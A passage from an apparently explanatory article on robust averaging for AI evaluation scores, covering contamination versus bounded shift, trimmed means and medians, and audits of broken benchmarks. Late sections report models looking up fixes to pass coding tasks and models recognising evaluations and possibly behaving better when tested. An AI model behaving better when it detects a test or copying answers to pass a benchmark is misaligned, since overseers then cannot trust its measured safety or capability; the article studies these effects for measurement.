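For the other half, suppose the scores are normal and θ is equally likely to be anywhere in a very wide range. After the joint shift, the recorded mean is θ plus normal noise with standard deviation ρ + σ/√n. The differences between the scores carry no information about θ, since all the scores moved together. A recorded mean of 72 is then as likely to be too high as too low, so no adjustment could reduce the error, and the mean's risk is also the minimum. The argument for constant shifts is the same, except that the adversary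 picks the direction of the shift at random.

Here the analyst does not know the direction of the shift. If an audit finds that a judge marks about 2 points too high, the analyst should subtract 2 points. The theorem applies to the uncertainty that remains after that correction.

### A case where the mean loses

The mean is not best in every problem with a bounded shift. Chao and Dobriban also consider uniform scores, which are spread evenly over a range of known width but unknown position. The smallest and largest scores are then close to the ends of the range, and without any shift, their midpoint is the minimax estimator. With 50 scores and a range 100 points wide, the midpoint has a root-mean-square error of 1.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the mean.

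Under a constant shift, the midpoint remains minimax for every ρ because both ends of the range move together and its width stays the same. Under a joint shift, the midpoint becomes fragile because it depends on only two scores, and an adversary can use the entire budget to shift them. Chao and Dobriban's upper bounds favour the midpoint for small ρ and the mean for large ρ. In the example, the bounds cross at ρ = 0.45 points.

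For budgets in between, their upper and lower bounds don't meet, so the best estimator is unknown. They conjecture that averaging two scores slightly further in from the ends would do better than either candidate. This doesn't contradict the main theorem, which assumes that the analyst either doesn't know the distribution's shape or knows that it is normal. Real evaluation scores seldom have ends as sharp as a uniform distribution's, so the midpoint is mainly of theoretical interest.

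### Other distances and losses

The newest version of Chao and Dobriban's paper extends the theory from W2 to W_r for any r ≥ 1, with the error raised to the power r. The mean remains exactly minimax for joint shifts. For independent shifts, the paper gives exact results for W2 with squared error, and upper and lower bounds otherwise.

With W1 and absolute error, the earlier proof works for normal scores with little change. The worst average absolute error under a joint shift is ρ + σ√(2/(πn)), or about 3.5 points for the 30 tasks.

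The distance and the measure of error have to match. A joint W1 budget limits only the average movement, so an adversary could leave 99 evaluations in 100 untouched and move every score in the remaining one by 100ρ. The average absolute error is still ρ, but the average squared error is 100ρ². The adversary can make the average squared error as large as they like by concentrating the movement in a smaller fraction of evaluations.

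Chao and Dobriban also show that ordinary least squares is exactly minimax for prediction in linear regression under W2 shifts. They have another result for estimating the density of scores at a single point, such as just above a pass mark. Dobriban explains that the best method here is the kernel density estimate, also a classical method, which averages over a window around the point. A larger shift calls for a wider window.

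The density is much harder to recover than the mean. If the density changes at a bounded rate and the budget is measured in W2, the floor is of order ρ^(2/5). At ρ = 0.01 that is about 0.16, ignoring constants, while the floor for the mean is 0.01. Chao and Dobriban knew only that the exponent lay between 1/3 and 2/3 until Dobriban found the exact value with GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model that suggested key steps for both bounds. The work took a few weeks, and Dobriban estimates that it could have taken several months without the model.

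### One argument for both floors

Zhu and colleagues showed that the minimum distance method is nearly optimal under either assumption with unlimited data. In this method, the analyst finds the candidate distribution closest to the record and reports its mean, using total variation distance for replacement corruption and W1 distance for a bounded shift.

Suppose two distributions in the family are within twice the budget of each other. An adversary who can reach a point halfway between them can turn both into the same record, so every estimator is wrong about one of them by at least half the difference between their means. The largest such difference within the family is called the modulus of continuity. The method of Zhu and colleagues chooses a distribution in the family that is within the budget of the record. The true distribution is also within the budget of the record, so the two are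 within twice the budget of each other, and the method's error is at most the modulus. Its worst-case error is therefore at most double the smallest that any estimator can achieve.

For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the calculation takes one line per assumption:

- Two bell curves whose means differ by m are m apart in W1. Setting m = 2ρ and halving it gives a floor of ρ, which the mean attains.
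- The same two curves are 2Φ(m/2) − 1 apart in total variation. Setting this to 2ε and halving m gives a floor of Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), or 0.25 at ε = 0.1. The median attains it, since 0.25 was also its worst case under replacement corruption.

This also explains why only contamination requires an assumption about tails. Two distributions within 2ρ in W1 can't have means more than 2ρ apart, whatever their shapes. But two distributions can be very close in total variation and still have means that are far apart, because a tiny fraction of the probability may lie on extreme values. Zhu and colleagues exclude this by requiring resilience, meaning that deleting a small fraction of a distribution can't change its mean much.

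### When both errors occur

Nietert and colleagues measure the combined damage with a modified Wasserstein distance, the smallest W1 distance achievable by altering up to a fraction ε of the probability. They aim to recover an entire distribution, possibly in many dimensions, and estimating a mean is the simplest case. If the true scores have a variance of at most 1, the best possible error for the mean is of order √ε + ρ, where √ε is the contamination floor and ρ is the shift budget.

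Pittas and Pensia show that the errors add in this way for lighter-tailed distributions too. The lower bound is easy to prove because the adversary may use either kind of corruption alone, so no estimator can beat the larger of the two error floors, which is at least half their sum. It is harder to find an estimator whose error is at most a constant times that sum.

Pittas and Pensia prove that a whole family of existing algorithms for contaminated data in high dimensions still works under a bounded shift, provided ε is below a small constant. Many such algorithms discard results that make the spread suspiciously large, and a bounded shift might defeat them by inflating the spread of genuine results, as it did with the error bar around the mean. But few results can move far, because if the average movement is ρ, at most a fraction ε of them can move by ρ/ε or more. With ρ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1,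 at most 10% can move by 0.1 standard deviations or more. An estimator can treat those as extra outliers, and the rest have nearly their original spread. Their proof uses the existence of such a subset.

This result refutes what Nietert and colleagues had suspected, that no fast algorithm could reach the optimal error for light-tailed data. Speed is an issue only in high dimensions, where each observation is a long list of numbers. For a single column of scores, a computer can quickly find the trimmed mean by sorting.

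Pittas and Pensia also state that the trimmed mean is rate-optimal, meaning that its worst error is within a constant factor of the best possible, under contamination, under bounded shift, and under the two combined. They rely on Lugosi and Mendelson (2021), who extended the trimmed mean to many dimensions. As the previous section explains, the trimming level α must be at least ε but not close to one half, so ε must be well below one half. For skewed scores, α should also shrink as ε does.

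Within those limits the constant factor can still affect the choice. Suppose the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 5% of the record is false in Huber's sense. Adding the two kinds of error with the formulas from the previous section, for a W1 budget and unlimited data, gives these worst cases in points:

| Average | ρ = 0.1 points | ρ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | No bound | No bound |
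| Trimmed mean (α = 6%) | At most 1.1 | At most 3.2 |
| Trimmed mean (α = 20%) | At most 0.9 | At most 3.9 |
| Median | 2.9 | 11 |

Heavier trimming gives the better guarantee when the shift is tiny, and lighter trimming does when the shift is 2 points. In the last column, no estimator can guarantee an error below 2 points, so the 6% trimmed mean is within a factor of 1.6 of the best possible.

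## Does the distinction survive on pass/fail scores and short scales?

The results so far apply to scores that can take any value, but many AI evaluations record only whether a model passed a task or whether a red-team attempt succeeded. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the mean is the pass rate or, in red-teaming, the attack success rate. For these scores, bounded shift and replacement corruption are the same assumption.

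### Why the assumptions merge

When scores can only be 0 or 1, a recorded score either equals the true score or differs from it by exactly 1. In any pairing of true and recorded scores, the average distance is therefore the fraction of pairs that differ. The smallest average over all pairings is W1, and the smallest fraction is the total variation distance, so the two are equal. For pass rates p and q, both are |p − q|. A shift budget of ρ = 0.05 therefore allows exactly the same records as replacing a fraction ε = 0.05 of the results.

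This is a special case of an inequality that Gibbs and Su (2002) prove in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. If D is the distance between the highest and lowest possible scores and d is the smallest distance between two different scores, then

d × (total variation) ≤ W1 ≤ D × (total variation).

On pass/fail scores, D and d are both 1. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) has a version for other Wasserstein distances and shows that W2 for these scores is the square root of the total variation distance. A W2 budget of 0.1 therefore allows at most 1% of results to flip.

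Huber's mixture remains a separate, milder assumption because it can't remove true results. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, worked out which true rates are compatible with a recorded rate q:

- Under replacement corruption, the true rate lies between q − ε and q + ε.
- Under Huber's mixture, it lies between (q − ε)/(1 − ε) and q/(1 − ε).

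If a model's recorded pass rate is 80% and ε is 5%, the true rate is between 75% and 85% under replacement, and between 78.9% and 84.2% under the mixture. In either case, the range can't go below 0% or above 100%. Horowitz and Manski argue that analysts should report such a range instead of a single robust estimate, since the data can't narrow it further.

The merger requires both the true and the recorded results to be pass or fail. But often a judge gives a score out of 100, and a program converts it to a verdict using a pass mark. Suppose the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the pass mark is at the mean. A judge who is 0.1 points too generous to everyone flips about 0.4% of the verdicts. An adversary who makes the same average change, but lifts only scores just below the mark, can flip about 9%, by the calculation used earlier for the median. A small ρ for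 the underlying scores therefore doesn't guarantee a small ε for the verdicts.

### The mean is hard to beat

Flipping a fraction ε of pass/fail results changes the pass rate by at most ε. If ε is 5%, an observed pass rate of 50% could come from a true rate of 45% or 55%, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 5 points, by the same halfway argument that Zhu and colleagues use. With unlimited data, the mean is therefore exactly minimax under replacement corruption.

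Under Huber's mixture, an analyst who knows ε can do somewhat better than the mean by reporting the midpoint of the range of possible true rates, (q − ε/2)/(1 − ε). For a recorded rate of 80%, this gives 81.6%. The midpoint's largest possible error is 2.6 points, compared with 5 points for the mean. Using the midpoint always reduces the worst-case error by slightly less than half.

Real samples add sampling error. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) studies results that fall into several categories, such as pass, fail and refusal. It shows that the ordinary sample proportions have an error of order 1/√n + ε even if the adversary sees the whole sample, and that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even under Huber's milder model. The paper states the lower bound for three or more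 categories, but the contamination part of the proof moves probability between only two, so that part also covers pass/fail results.

On 400 tasks, the standard error of a pass rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. Shifting the pass rate by that much takes 10 wrong verdicts, all in the same direction. Fewer wrong verdicts would affect the pass rate less than the choice of tasks does.

Corruption can't move a pass rate arbitrarily far, so the earlier definition of the breakdown point doesn't apply. Horowitz and Manski instead ask what fraction of the scores must be corrupted before an extreme value can no longer be ruled out. Under replacement corruption, that fraction is the smaller of q and 1 − q, where q is the observed pass rate. If a model passes 97% of tasks, its true pass rate could be 100% once ε reaches 3%.

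### What trimming and the median do to a pass rate

In sorted pass/fail results, all the 0s come before all the 1s. If the pass rate p is between α and 1 − α, trimming removes only failures at one end and only passes at the other, and the trimmed mean is

(p − α)/(1 − 2α).

It is 0 if p is below α, and 1 if p is above 1 − α.

| Mean | Trimmed mean (α = 10%) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0 |
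| 20% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 48% | 47.5% | 0 |
| 52% | 52.5% | 1 |
| 80% | 87.5% | 1 |
| 95% | 100% | 1 |

If the table shows failure rates, 10% trimming turns a 5% failure rate into zero. The failures may all be genuine, but trimming removes them because they are rare. It can't remove only the false results, since a false 1 looks the same as a true 1.

When the pass rate is between 10% and 90%, trimming 10% of the results from each end is harmless but useless. Anyone who knows the trimming fraction α can calculate the mean from the trimmed mean. Trimming also doesn't reduce the effect of errors. If 2% of the results are flipped from fail to pass, the mean rises by 2 points and the trimmed mean by 2.5.

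The median of pass/fail scores only shows which outcome is more common, so it can't distinguish a model that passes 55% of tasks from one that passes 95%. A few errors can also reverse the median when the pass rate is near one half. For example, wrongly recording 4% of the results as passes instead of fails raises the pass rate from 48% to 52% and changes the median from fail to pass.

### Ratings from 1 to 5

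Ratings on a short scale can be slightly wrong, so the two assumptions differ again, but only to a limited extent. On a 1-to-5 scale, the largest distance between two different ratings, D, is 4, and the smallest, d, is 1. By Gibbs and Su's inequality, replacing a fraction ε of the ratings requires a shift budget of at most 4ε, and a shift budget of ρ can change at most a fraction ρ of the ratings.

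Suppose a judge rates many answers. The judge could be generous and raise half of the 3s to 4, or a parsing bug could record half of the 5s as 1. Both errors use the same shift budget of 0.2.

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Trimmed mean (α = 20%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratings | 10% | 15% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 3.10 | 3.17 | 3 |
| Generous judge | 10% | 15% | 20% | 45% | 10% | 3.30 | 3.50 | 4 |
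| Parsing bug | 15% | 15% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3 |

The generous judge changes 20% of the ratings by one point each, and the bug changes 5% of them by four points each. Both move the mean by 0.2 points. The generous judge moves the trimmed mean by 0.33 and the median by 1. The bug doesn't change the median, but it moves the trimmed mean by 0.17, slightly less than it moves the mean.

A guarantee under one assumption can be converted into a guarantee under the other, but the conversion can weaken it by a factor of up to D/d. On an evenly spaced scale, D/d is the number of steps from bottom to top. It is 1 for pass/fail results, 4 for a 1-to-5 rating (including a five-level severity grade in red-teaming) and 100 for whole-number scores from 0 to 100.

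A short scale also makes the median coarse, even when none of the scores are corrupted. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked language models to rate answers from 1 to 9. They used the probability the model gave to each rating, rather than the single rating it would print, and summarised this distribution by its mean or median. They checked how often the better of two answers, according to human labels, received the higher score, counting a tie as half. On the 2,985 pairs in the RewardBench benchmark, GPT-4o reached 88.0% with the mean and 84.6% with the median. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% with the mean and 73.6% with the median.

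Ties explain much of the mean's advantage over the median. The median gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama, and the mean was right in about 70% of those pairs. On a 99-point scale, ties fell to 9% and 11%. Rounding the mean to a whole number also removed most of its advantage, lowering accuracy to 85.2% and 75.0%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against coarse scores than against the median, and it doesn't test either kind of corruption.

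### Where the choice matters most

On a bounded scale, a fraction ε of false results can move the mean by at most εD. How much that matters depends on how widely the true scores are spread. Suppose a test is marked out of 100 and the true scores are roughly normal, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. If 5% of the record is false in Huber's sense, the mean can be wrong by up to 3.5 points, which happens when all the false scores are 0. By the earlier formulas, the 20% trimmed mean can be wrong by up to about 0.75 points and the median by up to about 0.66. So the choice of estimator still matters on this scale, even though the mean's error is bounded.

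The distinction matters most for quantities with no fixed maximum, because a single false value can ruin their mean. Examples include task times and ratios such as speed-ups, which become huge when the denominator is close to zero. A reward model, which is trained to score another model's outputs, also typically produces a number with no upper or lower limit. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. It is 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand, 20.7 for one in a billion, and infinite for zero.

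The choice also matters again when pass/fail results have been averaged over groups of items. Suppose a model attempts 25 batches of 100 tasks and passes 50 tasks in each, but a scoring script wrongly fails 50 of the model's correct answers. If the script crashes on one batch and records every task in it as failed, that batch averages 0% and the other 24 average 50%. If the errors are spread evenly, every batch averages 48%.

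In both cases, the overall pass rate is 48% and the batch averages have fallen by 2 points on average. But the crash contaminates 4% of the batches, and the median of the batch averages is still 50%. The evenly spread errors are a bounded shift that affects every batch, so the median falls to 48% along with the mean. A robust average can correct for the crash because averaging within batches narrows the spread of the true scores, while the possible scores still range from 0% to 100%. If tasks are independent, the standard deviation is 50 points for a single result but only 5 points for a batch average, so a false 0% is ten standard deviations from the centre.

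### Range checks

If the true scores have a known range, an analyst can reject any value outside it or clip the value to the nearest limit. Either check would have caught the lost decimal point in the trading game if the game had a top score of 100. Clipping the 720 to 100 reduces the mean from 199.6 to 75.6, and dropping it gives 69.5. The true mean was 70. Even if the correct score is unknown, the true mean must be between 55.6 and 75.6, because the score must be between 0 and 100.

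A range check doesn't catch false values inside the range. If the decimal point had moved the other way, turning 72 into 7.2, the score would pass the check and the mean would be 57.0. But the error in the mean can't exceed εD, which here is one fifth of 100, or 20 points. Clipping never moves two scores further apart, so a bounded shift with budget ρ still moves the clipped mean by at most ρ. If contamination and a bounded shift both occur, the total error is at most εD + ρ.

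*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) compares averaging with and without a known range, for a reinforcement learning agent when an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the rewards it learns from. If the range is known and has width D, clipping and then averaging has an error of order εD, plus sampling error. If it is unknown, the method estimates cut-offs from half of the data, clips the other half to them, and averages the result. The error is then of order σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation. Ignoring constants, the known range gives the better guarantee if it is narrower than σ/√ε, which is ten standard deviations when ε is 1%.

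In their simulations, mean rewards are at most 10, and some of the corrupted rewards are −1,000,000. If one reward in a thousand is corrupted this way, the mean falls by about 1,000. Clipping rewards at −100 would reduce this drop to about 0.1. Large gains for robust averages in such experiments therefore partly reflect the lack of a range check. The same is true of *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), which reports gains of up to three orders of magnitude on judge scores when false values can fall far outside the scale, but about 19% on another attack.

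For quantities without a natural range, the analyst has to choose a limit, and one that is too low alters genuine results. Suppose task times follow the exponential distribution used earlier, with a mean of 1 hour. Counting every time above 3 hours as 3 hours lowers the mean to 0.95 hours. A limit of 5 hours lowers it only to 0.99 hours, and if 1% of the times are false, they can move the mean by at most 0.05 hours.

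## Which assumption fits the errors found in real evaluations?

So far, ε and ρ have been numbers that an analyst assumes. Researchers who checked real benchmarks found errors of both kinds, and some that neither assumption fits well. Wrong answer keys and broken tests look like contamination, because each corrupts some results and leaves the rest unchanged, but they are often too common for a robust average to handle. Rewording a prompt usually acts like a bounded shift, though the shift isn't always small. Only changing the evaluation can fix other errors, such as a scoring bug that affects every item or a model that behaves better because it recognises a test.

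### Wrong keys and broken tests

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for wrong answer keys, using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. In the version Land and Bikel used, a model with ability s matches the answer key with probability

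c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the probability of matching the key changes with ability, and c and d are the probabilities that very weak and very strong models match it. If the key is right, d should be close to 1. Stronger models match a wrong key less often because they more reliably pick the correct answer. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second fit was better.

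After dropping uninformative items, they flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164, or about 5%. They checked the flags against GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models. It rated 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged ones as mislabelled or subjective. These rates imply about 1,260 bad items, or 6–7% of the total, so the method flagged only slightly more than half of them. It can also flag an item whose answer key is correct, if weak models guess at random and strong ones agree on a plausible wrong answer.

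The flagged items make up less than 1% of the grade-school maths questions but 32% of the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench, a test for reward models. A single ε for the whole collection would be much too high for the maths questions and much too low for the chat questions.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found far more errors than that. Physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks, and on four of them they looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 308 errors they recorded, 194 came from a flawed question or key, 95 from a grader that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 from the model itself. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction, although the corrected score covers only the 116 of the 202 questions that remained.

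Correction also changed the order of the models on PHYBench, a set of problems up to Physics Olympiad level:

| Model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

The original grader compared the form of two formulas, so it gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key had the equivalent √6P/18. The 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had little to do with their ability in physics. GPT-5.6 Sol's new first place is also weak evidence that it is the best at physics, because with only 87 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The audit also favoured it slightly, because the physicists removed flawed questions only from those it had failed.

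On PRISM-Physics, another of the six, the grader rejected every GPT-5.6 Sol attempt on 74 of 100 questions. The physicists attributed 48 of these failures to the grader, 26 to flawed questions and none to the model. These errors affected too many results to count as a small fraction, and no average of the recorded scores could have shown that the model was right most of the time.

Coding benchmarks have similar problems. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and a program grades each solution by running tests on it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, audited the whole set and estimated that 15–24% of tasks are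 unsolvable.

Some of these tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. These errors partly cancel in the pass rate, but they may not cancel exactly. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, yet the best models pass 80.3%. If both figures are right, at least 10% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that a model with that score passed.

A model can pass a broken task by memorising the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from an older benchmark of 500 tasks. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter that the task description never explicitly asked for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the task, for at least some items. If a model has memorised only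 a few items, the error counts as contamination.

A high rate of bad items doesn't always change scores much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. Of the images taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label, but scoring against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. The same wrong label often lowers every model's score, so comparisons between models can remain accurate even when the absolute scores are badly wrong.

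Label errors matter more when models are nearly tied. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three lexicographers check suspicious items in a test of identifying a word's meaning in context. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best models then scored near 95%, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable. At that level, if 1% of labels are wrong and the models answer those items correctly, the bad labels cause a fifth of all recorded failures, which is enough to reorder models that differ by a fraction of a point.

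### Wording, format and sampling

Rewording a prompt can slightly change the chance of success on every item. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under each of three prompts. The first asked for the answer, the second described an expert tutor and a method of reasoning, and the third told the model to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Ku could show that every difference was smaller than 2 points for both models, but the data were too noisy to show this for two small models that scored around 60%.

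These are 2025 models, and a score of 98% has little room to move. Scores varied much more in newer measurements on an open-ended task. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how novel a model's description of an alien creature is, and compares its standard prompt with five rewordings. For the median pair of wordings, a model's mean score differed by 1.21 points on average. The rank correlation between the models' scores under two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75, so the order of the models often depended on the wording. One model scored 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. Each model wrote only 10 descriptions per rewording, so some of this variation is chance.

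The largest of these experiments, *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025), used 61 prompts to test ten models that answer questions about images and video. It found accuracy deviations of up to 15%. When Ismithdeen and colleagues ran open models repeatedly with the same prompt, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points, so chance doesn't explain the differences. Some of the prompts were deliberately odd, including one that told the model to act as a careless student. To limit their influence, *Promptception* summarised each model's results with a 10% trimmed mean over prompts. This treats odd prompts as contamination, which is sensible for someone who cares only about ordinary ones.

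On one benchmark, the small model InternVL2.5-1B scored 50.0% with the simplest prompt, against a trimmed mean of 43.6%. GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the simplest prompt, against a trimmed mean of 55.5%. The gap between the models was therefore 3.5 points with the simplest prompt and 11.9 points by trimmed mean.

Random sampling also changes many individual results, but more runs reduce its effect. In *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026), seven models released by October 2026 ranked the sentences on a page by importance. The median rank correlation between two samples from the same model ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across models, but averaging the two samples improved average precision, a ranking score between 0 and 1, by at most 0.006.

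Running the same prompt more times doesn't reduce the effect of its wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that picked 20 genes from the same data. Each prompt could give a very stable list over repeated runs. But for some models, two similar prompts gave lists with little overlap. An analyst who only repeats the original prompt may conclude that the result is reliable when it depends heavily on one phrase.

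Sometimes the change is too large to call a small shift. In Ku's study, turning off a model's reasoning before it answers lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. *Augur* (2026) reports a model that scored 0% with a generic prompt and 73% (8 of 11 cases) with the prompt its application normally uses. The sample is small, but the cause is clear, because with the generic prompt the model named actions outside the permitted set.

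A badly designed parser can have the same effect. The parser in *Auditing the Audit* (2026) could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. Changes in answer format then appeared to change the model's accuracy, but they mostly changed how many answers the parser could read. The paper recommends that a parser read at least 95% of answers before anyone interprets such a comparison.

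### Errors that fit neither assumption

A single mistake can affect a whole group of items. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules. In one set of 96 tax questions, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Correcting the program raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, without any change to the answers.

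If we treat this bug as contamination, ε is above 0.8, which exceeds the breakdown point of every average discussed here. But anyone who read a few of the rejected answers would probably have noticed it. Xiao and Cai found a less obvious shared error in another benchmark, where the program that computes the reference answers ignored an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero, making 27 of 300 references wrong. Errors can also spread between benchmarks. Land and Bikel traced some bad labels to older benchmarks that later ones had copied without checking.

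Huber's mixture describes clustered errors poorly because it assumes each result is corrupted independently of the others. Replacement corruption allows errors to cluster, so guarantees proved under it still hold if ε is at least the fraction of results that are corrupted.

Test leakage causes a different problem when it affects a whole dataset. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to a blog post by Hyrax (2026), the software company Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions came from looking up the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

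These numbers imply that the model had looked up the fix on about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it no longer could. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without the lookup, so counting every exposed item as a false result would overstate ε. Leakage from training is harder to measure because nobody can easily remove it from a finished model, and some developers may train on similar data to win a leaderboard.

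Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), about tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted awareness, where the model mentions being tested, from prompted awareness, where it can identify a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the institute's results for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often. For Claude Sonnet 5, however, Anthropic states in its system card that such mentions are significantly more frequent than in earlier models.

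A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites one experiment in which stated awareness had little effect on open models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, though it analyses behaviour in detail for only one model.

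If recognition does change behaviour, a serious error can look small. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 4% of real uses, but recognises 45% of test scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in those. The measured rate will be about 2.2%. Under replacement corruption, ε is only 1.8%, but false safe results replace nearly half of the dangerous ones.

### Telling the shapes apart

To see which kind of error is present, an analyst can score the same items twice and plot the difference for each item. When testing a corrected key or scoring program, the analyst should reuse the model's answers, as in Xiao and Cai's study, so that any item the correction doesn't affect has a difference of exactly zero. A new wording requires new answers, so the analyst should also rerun the old wording to see how much the results vary by chance.

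| Pattern in the differences | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Mostly zeros and a few large values | Contamination |
| Mostly small, non-zero values | Bounded shift |
| The same non-zero value everywhere | Constant shift, such as a generous scoring rule |
| Large values within one group of items | A shared bug or a copied error |

The same plot works for models' total scores. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) reports that an audit of its scoring rules found both patterns. One correction moved a single entry by 0.35 percentage points. Another stopped the scorer from penalising answers whose units weren't comparable, and raised every entry by between 0.05 and 2.62 points. Here the sparse error did less harm, so an analyst should look at the size of the differences as well as their number.

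With pass/fail results, the difference on each task in a single run can only be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose a new wording lowers the chance of passing by 2 points on each of 1,000 tasks. A single run will record about 20 fewer passes, and the plot will show large changes on some tasks and zeros on the rest, as it would under contamination. The analyst therefore has to run each task several times and compare pass rates. Even with 10 runs per wording, chance alone gives the difference in pass rates a standard deviation of about 22 points on a task the model passes half the time, so averages over groups of similar tasks are usually easier to read.

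### Estimating ε from an audit

The simplest way to estimate ε is to check a random sample of results. If auditors check 200 and find 10 wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or 1.5 points. An exact 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. Since a trimmed mean can fail completely if ε exceeds α, a cautious analyst should set α using the upper end of this interval. Even if the auditors find no errors in 200 results, ε could be as high as 1.5%.

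The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the items come from 20 templates, and a mistake in a template spoils every item made from it, the sample amounts to only about 20 independent checks, and the standard error is nearly 5 points.

An audit should sample passes as well as failures. Guo found that 11.1% of all ImageNet validation labels were wrong, but that 61% of labels were wrong for images that all 66 classifiers in one group had failed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks, but OpenAI had chosen those tasks because a strong model often failed them. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, which implies an overall rate of at least 16%. An audit of failures also can't find tests that accept bad solutions.

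Auditors make mistakes too. The two teams at OpenAI differed by 6.7 points on the same benchmark, more than sampling error would explain even if the 731 tasks were a random sample. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, describe a medical study that flagged a question when two AI models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. The method caught only 35.3% of flawed questions and correctly cleared 92.9% of sound ones. When these two rates are known, a standard correction is

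ε = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad items the method catches, and specificity is the share of good items it clears. With the rates from the medical study, flagging 10% of items implies an ε of about 10%, but flagging 15% implies 28%. A detector this weak is useful for finding questions to review, but not for estimating ε precisely.

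A random audit can also correct the mean directly. Suppose the 10 errors in the sample of 200 are 6 false failures and 4 false passes. Then ε is 5%, but the pass rate is too low by an estimated 1 point, with a standard error of 1.6 points. This estimate is more informative than the worst case of 5 points because the auditors know the direction of the errors as well as their number.

### Estimating ρ from rewording

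The shift budget ρ limits how far scores can be from the true scores, which no single wording produces. If the scores from two wordings are both within ρ of the true scores, they can be at most 2ρ apart, so ρ must be at least half the distance between them. For the model in *AlienBench* whose mean was 5.16 with one prompt and 7.97 with another, ρ must be at least 1.4 points, apart from sampling error.

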